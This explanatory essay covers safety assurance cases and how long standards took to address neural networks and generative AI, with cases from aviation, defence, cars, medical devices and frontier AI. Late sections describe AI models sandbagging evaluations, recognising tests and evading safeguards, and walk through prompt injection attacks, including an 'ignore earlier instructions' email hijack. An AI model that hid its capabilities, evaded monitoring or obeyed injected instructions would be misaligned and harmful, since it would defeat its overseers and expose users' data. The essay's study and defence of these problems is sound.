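For one failure in a billion hours, T is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, and a change to the software could mean starting the test again. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Because this testing is impractical, regulators instead accept evidence about how engineers specified, built and tested the software.

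## Standards that require a safety argument

Aviation regulators accept evidence that a company reviewed its requirements and tested every condition in its code, but someone still has to explain why those steps should make a crash unlikely. The committee behind DO-178 decided this when it chose the standard's objectives, and it left most of its reasoning out of the text. A standard that requires an assurance case requires the company to write out the reasoning for its own system.

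### How an assurance case works

Suppose a company builds a driverless cart for a warehouse. Its assurance case starts with a claim, that the cart will not injure anyone there. No test can show that directly, so the company divides it into sub-claims that tests can address: the cart detects anyone within 4 metres of its front, and it can stop within 2 metres. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate a, the stopping distance is

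vt + v²/(2a)

The cart travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in half a second and slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to react and 1 metre to brake.

The company then adds evidence for each sub-claim, the assumptions behind it, and any facts that suggest the sub-claim may be false. A year later it replaces the cart's laser scanner with a camera and a neural network.

| Part of the case | With the laser scanner | With the camera and neural network |
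|---|---|---|
| Claim | The cart will not injure anyone in the warehouse | Same wording, but support is now missing |
| Sub-claim on detection | It detects anyone within 4 metres | Same wording |
| Evidence on detection | The scanner registered every test object at 4 metres | Irrelevant, because the scanner has gone |
| Assumption on detection | Anything solid reflects the laser | People in the warehouse look like those in the training pictures |
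| Sub-claim on stopping | It stops within 2 metres | False if the network is slower: a reaction time of 1 second makes it 3 metres |
| Evidence on stopping | Timing and braking tests | The braking tests still count, but the timing tests do not |
| Counter-evidence | Two people stepped out from behind shelves, closer than 2 metres | Still unanswered, and now more serious |

When the technique changes, the top claim of a safety argument would stay the same, but the evidence and assumptions behind it go out of date. A company can show with a few tests that a scanner detects people, because the scanner reacts to anything solid. If the company switches to a neural network that learned to detect people from examples, it needs statistical evidence. If the network correctly detects 1,000 people in a row, the company can be 95% confident only that the network misses fewer than about three in 1,000,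 and only for people like those in the test.

A good safety case shows the company exactly which work to redo, but only if someone revisits it. Engineers often draw cases as diagrams of linked boxes, using Goal Structuring Notation, so they can follow the links from a changed part to the claims that depend on it. This gets harder as the case grows. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* proposes a method for doing it because many safety engineers had no systematic way to work out how a change affected their argument.

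### Rules for air traffic control software

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) applied this approach in SW01, a set of draft rules for the software that air traffic controllers use. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) calls this goal-based regulation. The rules set an aim, as an outcome-based standard does, and the company has to argue that it has met the aim.

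Critics object to prescriptive rules partly because the rules fall behind as practice changes, and partly because they blur who is responsible for safety. A company that has done everything on the regulator's list can blame the list after an accident, even though the company is legally responsible for safety.

SW01 requires evidence that the safety requirements are the right ones, that the software meets them, that engineers can trace each one into the design, and that other functions do not interfere. It also requires all the evidence to come from a known version of the software, which addresses the most common reason a safety argument goes out of date. If the supplier of the warehouse cart's neural network sends an update, every test result in the safety case applies to a version the company no longer runs.

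The amount of evidence required depends on the risk, on a scale from one to five. Penny and colleagues distinguish direct evidence, such as a test result, from backing evidence that the result is trustworthy, such as proof that the test equipment worked. At the higher levels, the CAA expects a second, independent argument, partly because testing alone cannot convincingly show that software fails less often than about once in 100,000 hours.

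Contractors who had worked under goal-based parts of British defence standards had often found it hard to write a reasonable argument. Few had their own safety experts. Many brought experts in after finishing the design, when it was too late to choose parts that would be easier to defend, and some had never collected the data an argument needed. Penny and colleagues expected these habits to take several years to change. They also looked for a procedure for setting the level of evidence but found none good enough to put in a regulation, so the company proposes a level and the regulator accepts or rejects it.

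### The British defence standards

Britain's Ministry of Defence has tried both naming methods and requiring a safety argument for the same kinds of equipment, so its standards come closest to a controlled comparison. Its 1991 interim standard for safety-critical software, Def Stan 00-55, required contractors to use formal methods (mathematical proofs), for which DO-178 had no supplement until 2011. A second edition in 1997 kept the requirement for the most critical software. A companion standard, Def Stan 00-56, covered safety management for whole systems, and the GlobalSpec standards catalogue lists a December 1996 edition.

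On 17 December 2004 the Ministry of Defence issued a new edition of 00-56, which also took over the subject of 00-55. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the new edition stopped mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. This allowed more flexibility, especially for systems that used commercial off-the-shelf parts. The new edition, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2004), calls for effort in proportion to the system's risk and complexity.

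Like 2167A, 00-55 went out of date because of a false assumption, even though formal methods still worked. It assumed that contractors wrote their software for the job and could therefore specify it in mathematics and prove things about it. A contractor that buys an operating system usually has no such specification and can't rewrite the code. The ministry had noticed the problem by November 1999, when it published a policy paper on safety-critical software that its contractors had not developed themselves. Penny and colleagues describe the policy as similar to SW01 but still without detailed guidance. The ministry updated the standard to match five years later.

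Software-specific text then returned. In June 2007 the ministry reissued 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, to make it clearer and remove the "interim" label. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, introduces a separate best-practice document that advises contractors on how to satisfy that edition when the system contains software. In the mid-2010s the ministry revived 00-55 itself, this time relying largely on civil software standards. Software-specific text probably returned because, as Penny and colleagues had already seen, contractors new to safety arguments and the officials who judge their arguments need to know what a good one contains.

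This history is not a clean test of the two approaches, because Penny and colleagues counted parts of the 1990s standards as goal-based, so contractors in that decade already had to supply some arguments along with the named methods. The software also changed over the same years. Standards that asked for arguments were still revised. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) is the eighth edition, five editions after the 2004 one. The requirement for a safety case lasted through all of them, while the requirement for formal methods lasted about 13 years. We can't tell from these dates which approach kept more people safe.

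### Self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars made the problem of testing worse. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used the same 3/λ calculation to find that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than those drivers. Nobody could list the methods a safe car should use, either, because developers were still inventing them.

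On 1 April 2020 the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, the first standard dedicated to the safety of fully autonomous vehicles. The 281-page standard does not prescribe a technology or a road test. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, the engineer who led its development, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Developers have to produce a safety case covering essentially everything that matters to the vehicle's safety, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). The standard includes long lists to remind them of what can go wrong, such as encounters with bicycles or construction vehicles.

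Because UL 4600 requires a safety argument, it can cover machine learning without specifying a kind of network or a way to train it. A developer has to argue that whatever it uses to recognise pedestrians, whether a neural network or something else, is good enough. Older vehicle standards deal with hardware and software faults and with functions that don't perform well enough. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), they are insufficient for highly automated vehicles that depend on machine learning.

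In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman's team anticipates the objection that a standard in 2020 was premature, and says that UL 4600 will not lock in outdated technology because it is a way to judge the safety case. That is mostly right, but UL 4600 also has requirements on sensors and on tracking objects, and Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists revisions to both less than two years after the first edition. A third edition in March 2023 added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Three editions in three years is much faster than ISO's pace. The frequent changes are a good sign, because the standard's list of prompts records lessons learned and should grow as vehicles have accidents. If the list omits a hazard, the developer must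 still argue that the whole vehicle is safe, although a careless developer may only answer the prompts.

If a safety case rests on an assumption that is no longer true, only the developer and any assessor it gave access to are in a position to notice. The developer doesn't have to publish its case, and an assessment report records how far the developer met the standard but not what the argument was. The standard is voluntary, but a US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of autonomous trucks to show through a safety case that their vehicles are at least as safe as ordinary ones, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

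### Nimrod and the objections to safety cases

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod eighteen months earlier. According to the official inquiry's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books, the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway".

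Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the ministry had contracted out all the work on the safety case, and that few of the crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The manufacturers had left 40% of the risks open or badly dealt with, including the one that killed the crew.

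Several of his criticisms of military safety cases in general concern age. Consultants reconstructed an old aircraft's original design from decades-old paperwork and argued that the design was safe, ignoring wear and changes in use. The Nimrod fleet was flying much more in the years before the accident, and its maintenance problems were growing. A case dated 2005 could therefore describe an aircraft as it was in the 1970s. Many cases went unused once they were finished. Auditors checked whether the company had followed the procedure for writing a case, but seldom whether the argument was any good.

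Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard much the same about railway safety cases, so one bad contract doesn't explain all these problems. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended making them short, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. According to *Nimrod Review*, a statement Haddon-Cave made in December 2009, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

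In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that when a regulator asks people to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and explain away whatever doesn't fit. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could kill someone. The new name that Haddon-Cave proposed and the row for counter-evidence in the warehouse example have the same aim. These remedies help only if somebody competent looks for counter-evidence, preferably somebody whose employer doesn't profit from a favourable answer. Haddon-Cave quotes the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that people more often lack the skills to challenge a safety case than the skills to write one.

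Leveson's objection matters even more when techniques change, because engineers who have already argued that a system is safe have an incentive to see the next version as a small change that the old argument covers.

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications for NASA and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, supported mostly by experience and expert opinion rather than measured comparisons. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards* (2012), Rae and McDermid asked whether there was empirical reason to prefer goal-based or prescriptive standards, and reached no definite conclusion. Better evidence would be hard to get because disasters are rare, and industries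 that adopt safety cases often do so after a disaster and usually change other things at the same time.

### Arguments about frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write arguments of this kind, partly because their own safety frameworks call for them. One risk they consider is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is built like an assurance case, with eight numbered claims, several of which have sub-claims. One claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which roughly means the ability to do something harmful without anyone noticing. Another is that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally, which is supported partly by experience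 with earlier models. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the models' training or the company's safeguards, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

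A low rating that rests on limited capabilities has a short life. A model can cause this kind of catastrophe only if it is capable of it, is misaligned in a way that leads it to try, and gets past the safeguards:

risk = P(capable) × P(tries, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

Suppose that evaluators put the first probability at 2%, but have such weak evidence on training and safeguards that they can say only that the other two are each below 30%. The risk is then below 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.2%. If the next model is certainly capable, the first probability becomes 1 and the limit rises to 9%, fifty times higher, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model's aims or the safeguards. The numbers are invented, but they show why an honest rating of "low" can become outdated within one model release. Training and safeguards might improve in the meantime, but the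 company would need better evidence about them before the new model arrived.

By June, it was already becoming harder to show that models' capabilities were limited. That month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on general trends and on what Anthropic told it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the separate risk that models speed up AI research itself, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later.

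Stating when a safety argument expires would make it harder to keep using it after its premises have failed. An earlier Anthropic document had something close to an expiry condition. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued in 2025 that its assessment of two Claude models would also apply to later models within a "specified scope of applicability". A standard could require every safety case to name its premises and the observations that would invalidate it. A case based on limited capabilities might become invalid if a model completed any task from an agreed list, or if developers used a substantially new training method.

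The condition also has to cover failures of the test itself. If a case lapses only when a test shows a dangerous capability, it can continue indefinitely once the test is too easy to distinguish one model from the next, or if a model deliberately does badly on it. It would be safer for the case to lapse as soon as evaluators can no longer set an upper limit on a model's capability, as happened with METR's software tasks in June. A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop, but it would have to be soon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI with confidence even over months. Cotra also complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. One of Anthropic's claims is that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely"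 to be mitigated, and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong.

A standard with an expiry condition also needs to set out what happens when a safety argument expires. When approval for DES products ran out in 2007, federal agencies had to stop using them, but they could switch to AES. A company whose safety argument expires has no replacement ready, and it will be under commercial pressure to write one quickly for a model it is already using. The standard would therefore have to specify in advance what the company must stop doing until it has a new argument, such as letting the model change its own monitoring software without a person's approval.

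## How long neural networks took to enter product safety standards

The company with the warehouse cart could replace a laser scanner with a neural network and keep the structure of its safety argument. Makers of cars, factory controls and aircraft had a harder time, because their industries' standards describe in detail how engineers should specify, write and check software. Those standards assume that a person decided what each part of the program does, but a neural network's behavior depends on millions of numerical weights that no person chooses. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit a collection of examples.

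### Why the software standards did not fit

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, follows the V-model. Engineers first derive safety requirements from hazards, such as driving too close to the car ahead. They then turn the requirements into a design and the design into code, checking each step against the one before.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how the standard applies when a component is a trained model. ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification, but nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian. Engineers can write partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to reject some false detections. For the rest, they rely on training examples, which can't include everything a car will meet and may include few of the rare situations that matter most for safety.

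Reading the code doesn't help much, because no line of it is about pedestrians. Test coverage, which works well for the aircraft alarm, is nearly useless for a network. The network does much the same arithmetic on every picture, so processing a single photograph can run almost every statement in the program. Engineers can still use some of the standard's other techniques, such as testing extreme inputs or injecting faults by breaking links in the network. But a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a trained model.

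In a follow-up paper, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 and calculated how many of the verification and testing methods would still apply to machine learning. They gave double weight to methods that the standard highly recommends.

| Problem | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
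|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector usually has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply to it. These figures are shares of a list and depend on the researchers' judgment of which methods still applied, so they don't measure how much less safe the car is. They do show that more effort wouldn't let an engineer follow the standard properly.

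### Road vehicles

Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, took over image recognition after 2012. That year a network from the University of Toronto won the field's main contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. ISO had published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011, too early to address deep learning. In October 2015 Tesla switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that used Mobileye camera software built on deep networks. Two years later Salay and colleagues described machine learning as playing "an ever-increasing role" in driver assistance and self-driving.

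The second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, was still written for conventional software. Work on a third edition began in October 2024, according to DIN's project record *Road vehicles*. ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety* lists one part as still a working draft. The certification company UL expects publication in 2027. Its *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* says the new edition will adapt the software requirements to machine learning and include guidelines on training data.

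The lag depends on when carmakers adopted neural networks. October 2015 is a defensible date, because from then on Tesla's customers were relying on them on public roads. But one company's cars don't amount to wide use, and on a stricter reading the count starts in September 2017, when researchers could describe an industry trend. If ISO publishes the third edition in late 2027, the figures are roughly:

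| Adoption date | Recognition time | Drafting time | Coverage lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 9 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| September 2017 | 7 years | 3 years | 10 years |

Whichever date is used, recognition took more than twice as long as drafting should take, so faster ballots would have made little difference. The committee's best chance was the 2018 edition, but it missed that chance and waited almost six years before starting another edition.

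ISO moved sooner in separate documents. The first dealt with hazards that arise without a malfunction, a problem that had already proved fatal with Autopilot. In May 2016 a Tesla with Autopilot on drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla driver. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky. US regulators investigated and found no defect. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions and excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken, so a company could have followed it perfectly and found nothing to fix.

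ISO 21448, issued as a Publicly Available Specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, requires developers to look for conditions, such as glare, in which a working system makes a dangerous mistake, and to test for them. This suits neural networks well, because most of their mistakes aren't faults in the usual sense. But while ISO was drafting the specification, Salay and Czarnecki pointed out that it dealt with the whole vehicle and left out how to develop the software. The 2022 edition discusses machine learning in an annex, so on a generous reading, coverage began then.

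More specific text came in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements, so the document calls for an assurance argument for each project instead. It also covers matters that older standards had no reason to mention, including how to decide what a dataset must contain, how to analyse it for gaps and when to retrain a model after the car is on sale. One annex reviews ISO 26262 for gaps in its treatment of machine learning, as Salay and Czarnecki had done six years earlier.

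The lag to ISO/PAS 8800 is seven years counting from 2017, or nine counting from 2015. Its requirements are voluntary. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication, and has abandoned two preliminary projects to replace it. The first part of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, entered the ISO committee's programme on 7 October 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 reaches its six-year limit in December 2030, so the committee has about four years to finish a replacement.

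### Industrial equipment

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics, such as emergency shutdown systems, and ISO 26262 is its automotive version. IEC 61508 isn't harmonised under any EU directive, but Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) describes it as widely used for critical software. The standard has four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million hours.

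Unlike ISO 26262, the 2010 edition mentions AI. A table of software techniques lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which means using AI to decide what to do after something has gone wrong. The table is neutral on this technique at level 1 and advises against it at higher levels. The entry covers one narrow use and predates the deep learning boom, but engineers can easily read it as advice about AI in general, as Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* does. A company can still use a technique that the standard advises against if it explains why and its assessor agrees.

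In January 2024, ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a Technical Report known as TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs extra methods, and no sufficient set of methods is yet known for class III. According to the contents list from Standards Australia, an annex goes through which of IEC 61508's software techniques apply to AI. This is useful to engineers, but a Technical Report doesn't count as coverage by a safety standard.

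Voting on the final text of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, about 17 years after the second edition. The new edition mostly leaves AI to other documents. A draft that BSI released for comment applies the standard to class II technology only together with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The third part of that specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples and was still a draft in April 2026.

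Referring to a separate document has the same advantage as NIST's separate lists of ciphers, but the new edition may come out before all the documents it relies on are ready. No good evidence shows when neural networks became widely used in industrial safety functions. Counting from the 2012 contest, which is certainly too early, gives a lag of 15 years.

### Aircraft

In aviation, the standards may arrive before the technique is common. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, says AI is moving from experiments into practical use, and that near-term uses will likely support people's decisions and analyse data. DO-178C and its companion standards don't suit trained models, for much the same reasons that ISO 26262 doesn't. The aviation bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a new standard. The committee began with a survey of the gaps, SAE International's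 *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021).

The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026, according to its slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists a target of 31 December 2026. Even if the committee meets that date, it will have spent seven years on the standard.

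The first issue of ARP6983 will also be much narrower than its title suggests, covering only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and don't change in flight. It stops at Level C, so it can't be used for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The committee chose these limits to keep the risk down while engineers gain experience, and left reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for a second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of that gap in June 2027. As an SAE "recommended practice", ARP6983 is not binding by itself, although a regulator can accept it as a way of meeting the rules.

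EASA issued the first version of its guidance, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, in December 2021. Level 1 means AI that assists a person. The guidance isn't binding, but a company can act on it, so by a strict reading aviation had coverage before neural networks were in wide use, which makes its lag negative. Formal rules are taking longer. EASA proposed general specifications in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026, and its responses were still pending in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the general specifications for 2027, with work on particular areas of aviation continuing into 2028.

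### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration allowed neural networks in medical devices before there was a standard for them. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting them. The company had to show that the device worked, as it would have for any other new device. A significant change to an authorised device generally needs a new submission, so companies mostly froze their models after authorisation, even though training on new scans could have improved them.

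The FDA's answer was the predetermined change control plan, which it proposed in 2019. A company submits the plan along with its device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again.

Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans, and wants to retrain it for scanners from other manufacturers. Its plan might say that each new version must find at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raise no more false alarms than the old one. A version that passes can go to hospitals. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, that change is outside the plan and needs a new submission.

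The test needs care, because a company can keep retraining until something passes. If a substandard version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

So the plan also has to limit how often the company can reuse the same test scans.

Congress gave the FDA clear legal authority for these plans in December 2022, and the agency finished its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. The law came about five years after IDx-DR and the guidance about seven. The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan limits what the company can change without a new review. Most of the standards in this section cover one version of a product and leave engineers to work out how much of the evidence still holds after an update. A change plan settles this before the update is made, at least for changes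 the company can foresee.

| Text | Start of the count | Specific text | Lag in years | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, annex on machine learning | 2017 (or 2015) | 2022 | 5 (or 7) | Guidance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2017 (or 2015) | 2024 | 7 (or 9) | Voluntary requirements |
| ISO 26262, third edition | 2017 (or 2015) | 2027, expected | 10 (or 12) | Voluntary requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No good date | None, information only | – | None |
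| IEC 61508, third edition | No good date, but after 2012 | 2027, expected | Less than 15 | Voluntary requirements, mostly in other documents |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Not yet in wide use | End of 2026, target | None so far | Recommended practice |
| EASA general specifications | Not yet in wide use | 2027, planned | None so far | Regulator's specifications |
| FDA change plans | 2018, early device | 2022 law, 2024 guidance | 5 and 7 | Law, with non-binding guidance |

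### What engineers did in the meantime

Carmakers used neural networks despite the gap in ISO 26262. In the United States, they certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't require ISO 26262, so the gap couldn't prevent them from selling cars. From 2020, makers of fully autonomous vehicles could follow UL 4600, but driver assistance systems, which are in far more cars, had no equivalent standard.

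Careful engineers put the neural network inside a conventional program, and Salay and colleagues recommended several ways to do this. One is to train two networks on different data and compare their outputs, since a disagreement means that at least one is wrong. Another is to write a program by hand that restricts the network to actions already known to be safe. They advised against end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because these have no separate parts to inspect. Tesla began releasing driver-assistance software of roughly that kind in early 2024, replacing hundreds of thousands of lines of hand-written code, months before ISO/PAS 8800 came out at the end of that year.

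Manufacturers also relied on the driver. ISO 26262 sets a lower integrity level for a hazard that the driver can easily control, so the software seems less critical if the driver is assumed to be attentive. Sixteen months after the Florida crash, Salay and colleagues warned that drivers come to trust automation and stop watching the road, and that the standard didn't count this as a hazard because nothing had malfunctioned.

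Aircraft makers couldn't go ahead in the same way, because a regulator has to approve a design before the aircraft can carry passengers. A company that wanted to use a neural network had no agreed standard to cite, which favoured modest uses. Ryan reports that one finalist in a competition EASA ran in September was a cockpit system that helps pilots compare their options and leaves the decision to them.

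Keeping a technique out of safety standards can also cause harm. EASA accepts that some uses of AI reduce risks in ways that conventional methods can't, and those risks remain while approval is delayed. Nobody has measured whether aviation's caution prevented more harm than it caused. The lack of rules for neural networks in car standards didn't slow manufacturers down, but each one decided for itself how much evidence was enough, and outsiders had no agreed standard for checking that decision.

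## How long generative AI and agents took to enter standards

Carmakers had been using neural networks for at least seven years when ISO published a document on how to argue that the networks were safe. Generative AI, which produces text, pictures or computer code on request, spread much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 a third of the roughly 1,700 managers surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations were using generative AI regularly. Usable official advice followed about 15 months after the survey, far sooner than it had for cars. Standards with legal weight have taken much longer, and most of those Europe ordered in 2023 are still drafts.

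### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. Suppose a company sets up a model to summarise incoming email, and an attacker sends a message telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the latest invoice to another address. The model may treat the message as an instruction, and if the company has also let it send email, the attacker gets the invoice.

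Riley Goodside, a data scientist, publicly demonstrated prompt injection on OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it. Within days people were using it to hijack a Twitter bot that a jobs website ran on GPT-3, so the lag in standards starts that month. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker can do this without talking to the model, which is called indirect prompt injection. Instructions hidden on a web page could redirect Microsoft's Bing chatbot when it read the page.

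Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no reliable equivalent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A standard that had required one of those defences by name would have gone out of date almost at once.

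OWASP, a non-profit network of software security volunteers, published the first widely used text on the attack in August 2023, 11 months after Goodside's demonstration. It was a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models, with prompt injection first. OWASP advised developers to give the model only the access it needs, have a person approve important actions, and keep outside text separate from the user's instructions.

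NIST followed in January 2024 with a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection and describes possible mitigations, but it is mainly a guide to terminology, so it is a borderline case of coverage. NIST's guidance on generative AI, published that July, is a clearer case. It suggests that organisations have testers attack their systems, including with prompt injection.

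Requirements arrived in April 2025, when ETSI, one of the EU's three recognised standards bodies with CEN and CENELEC, published an AI security specification, TS 104 223. It is based on a British government code and lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. It says developers "shall" analyse the threats to their system, test it, and give it only the permissions it needs on other systems. By January 2026 ETSI had turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary and isn't harmonised under the AI Act, so following it gives no legal presumption of compliance.

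A separate draft standard on cybersecurity, from CEN and CENELEC, could receive one. The committee had shared the draft with the European Commission by November 2025. It was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

The central advice, to limit what a hijacked model can do, hardly changed between OWASP's list and ETSI's standard. It has lasted because it doesn't depend on stopping the attack. OWASP's volunteers had the right advice within a year, and most of the remaining time went into turning it into requirements.

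### Generative models

ISO and IEC published their basic vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, but had written most of it earlier. The framework is voluntary and sets out a process in which organisations set up oversight, work out where a system could do harm, measure the risks and deal with them. It mentions generative models only as an example of a method that a system might use.

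A company could still apply the framework to a chatbot, just as it could apply the 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 to cloud computing. But the framework didn't mention that chatbots may invent court cases, or that testers should try to get dangerous instructions out of them.

NIST filled this gap with its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. The profile describes 12 risks, including false statements that the model presents confidently, and suggests more than 200 actions. An October 2023 presidential order had given NIST 270 days to write it, and NIST met the deadline. The lag was 15 months from the McKinsey survey and nine months from the order.

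ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. It works much like ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, and organisations can be certified to it. But it covers the management of AI, and it also requires organisations to assess how their systems affect people. Its requirements apply to all kinds of AI systems, so by the strict rule it doesn't cover generative AI specifically.

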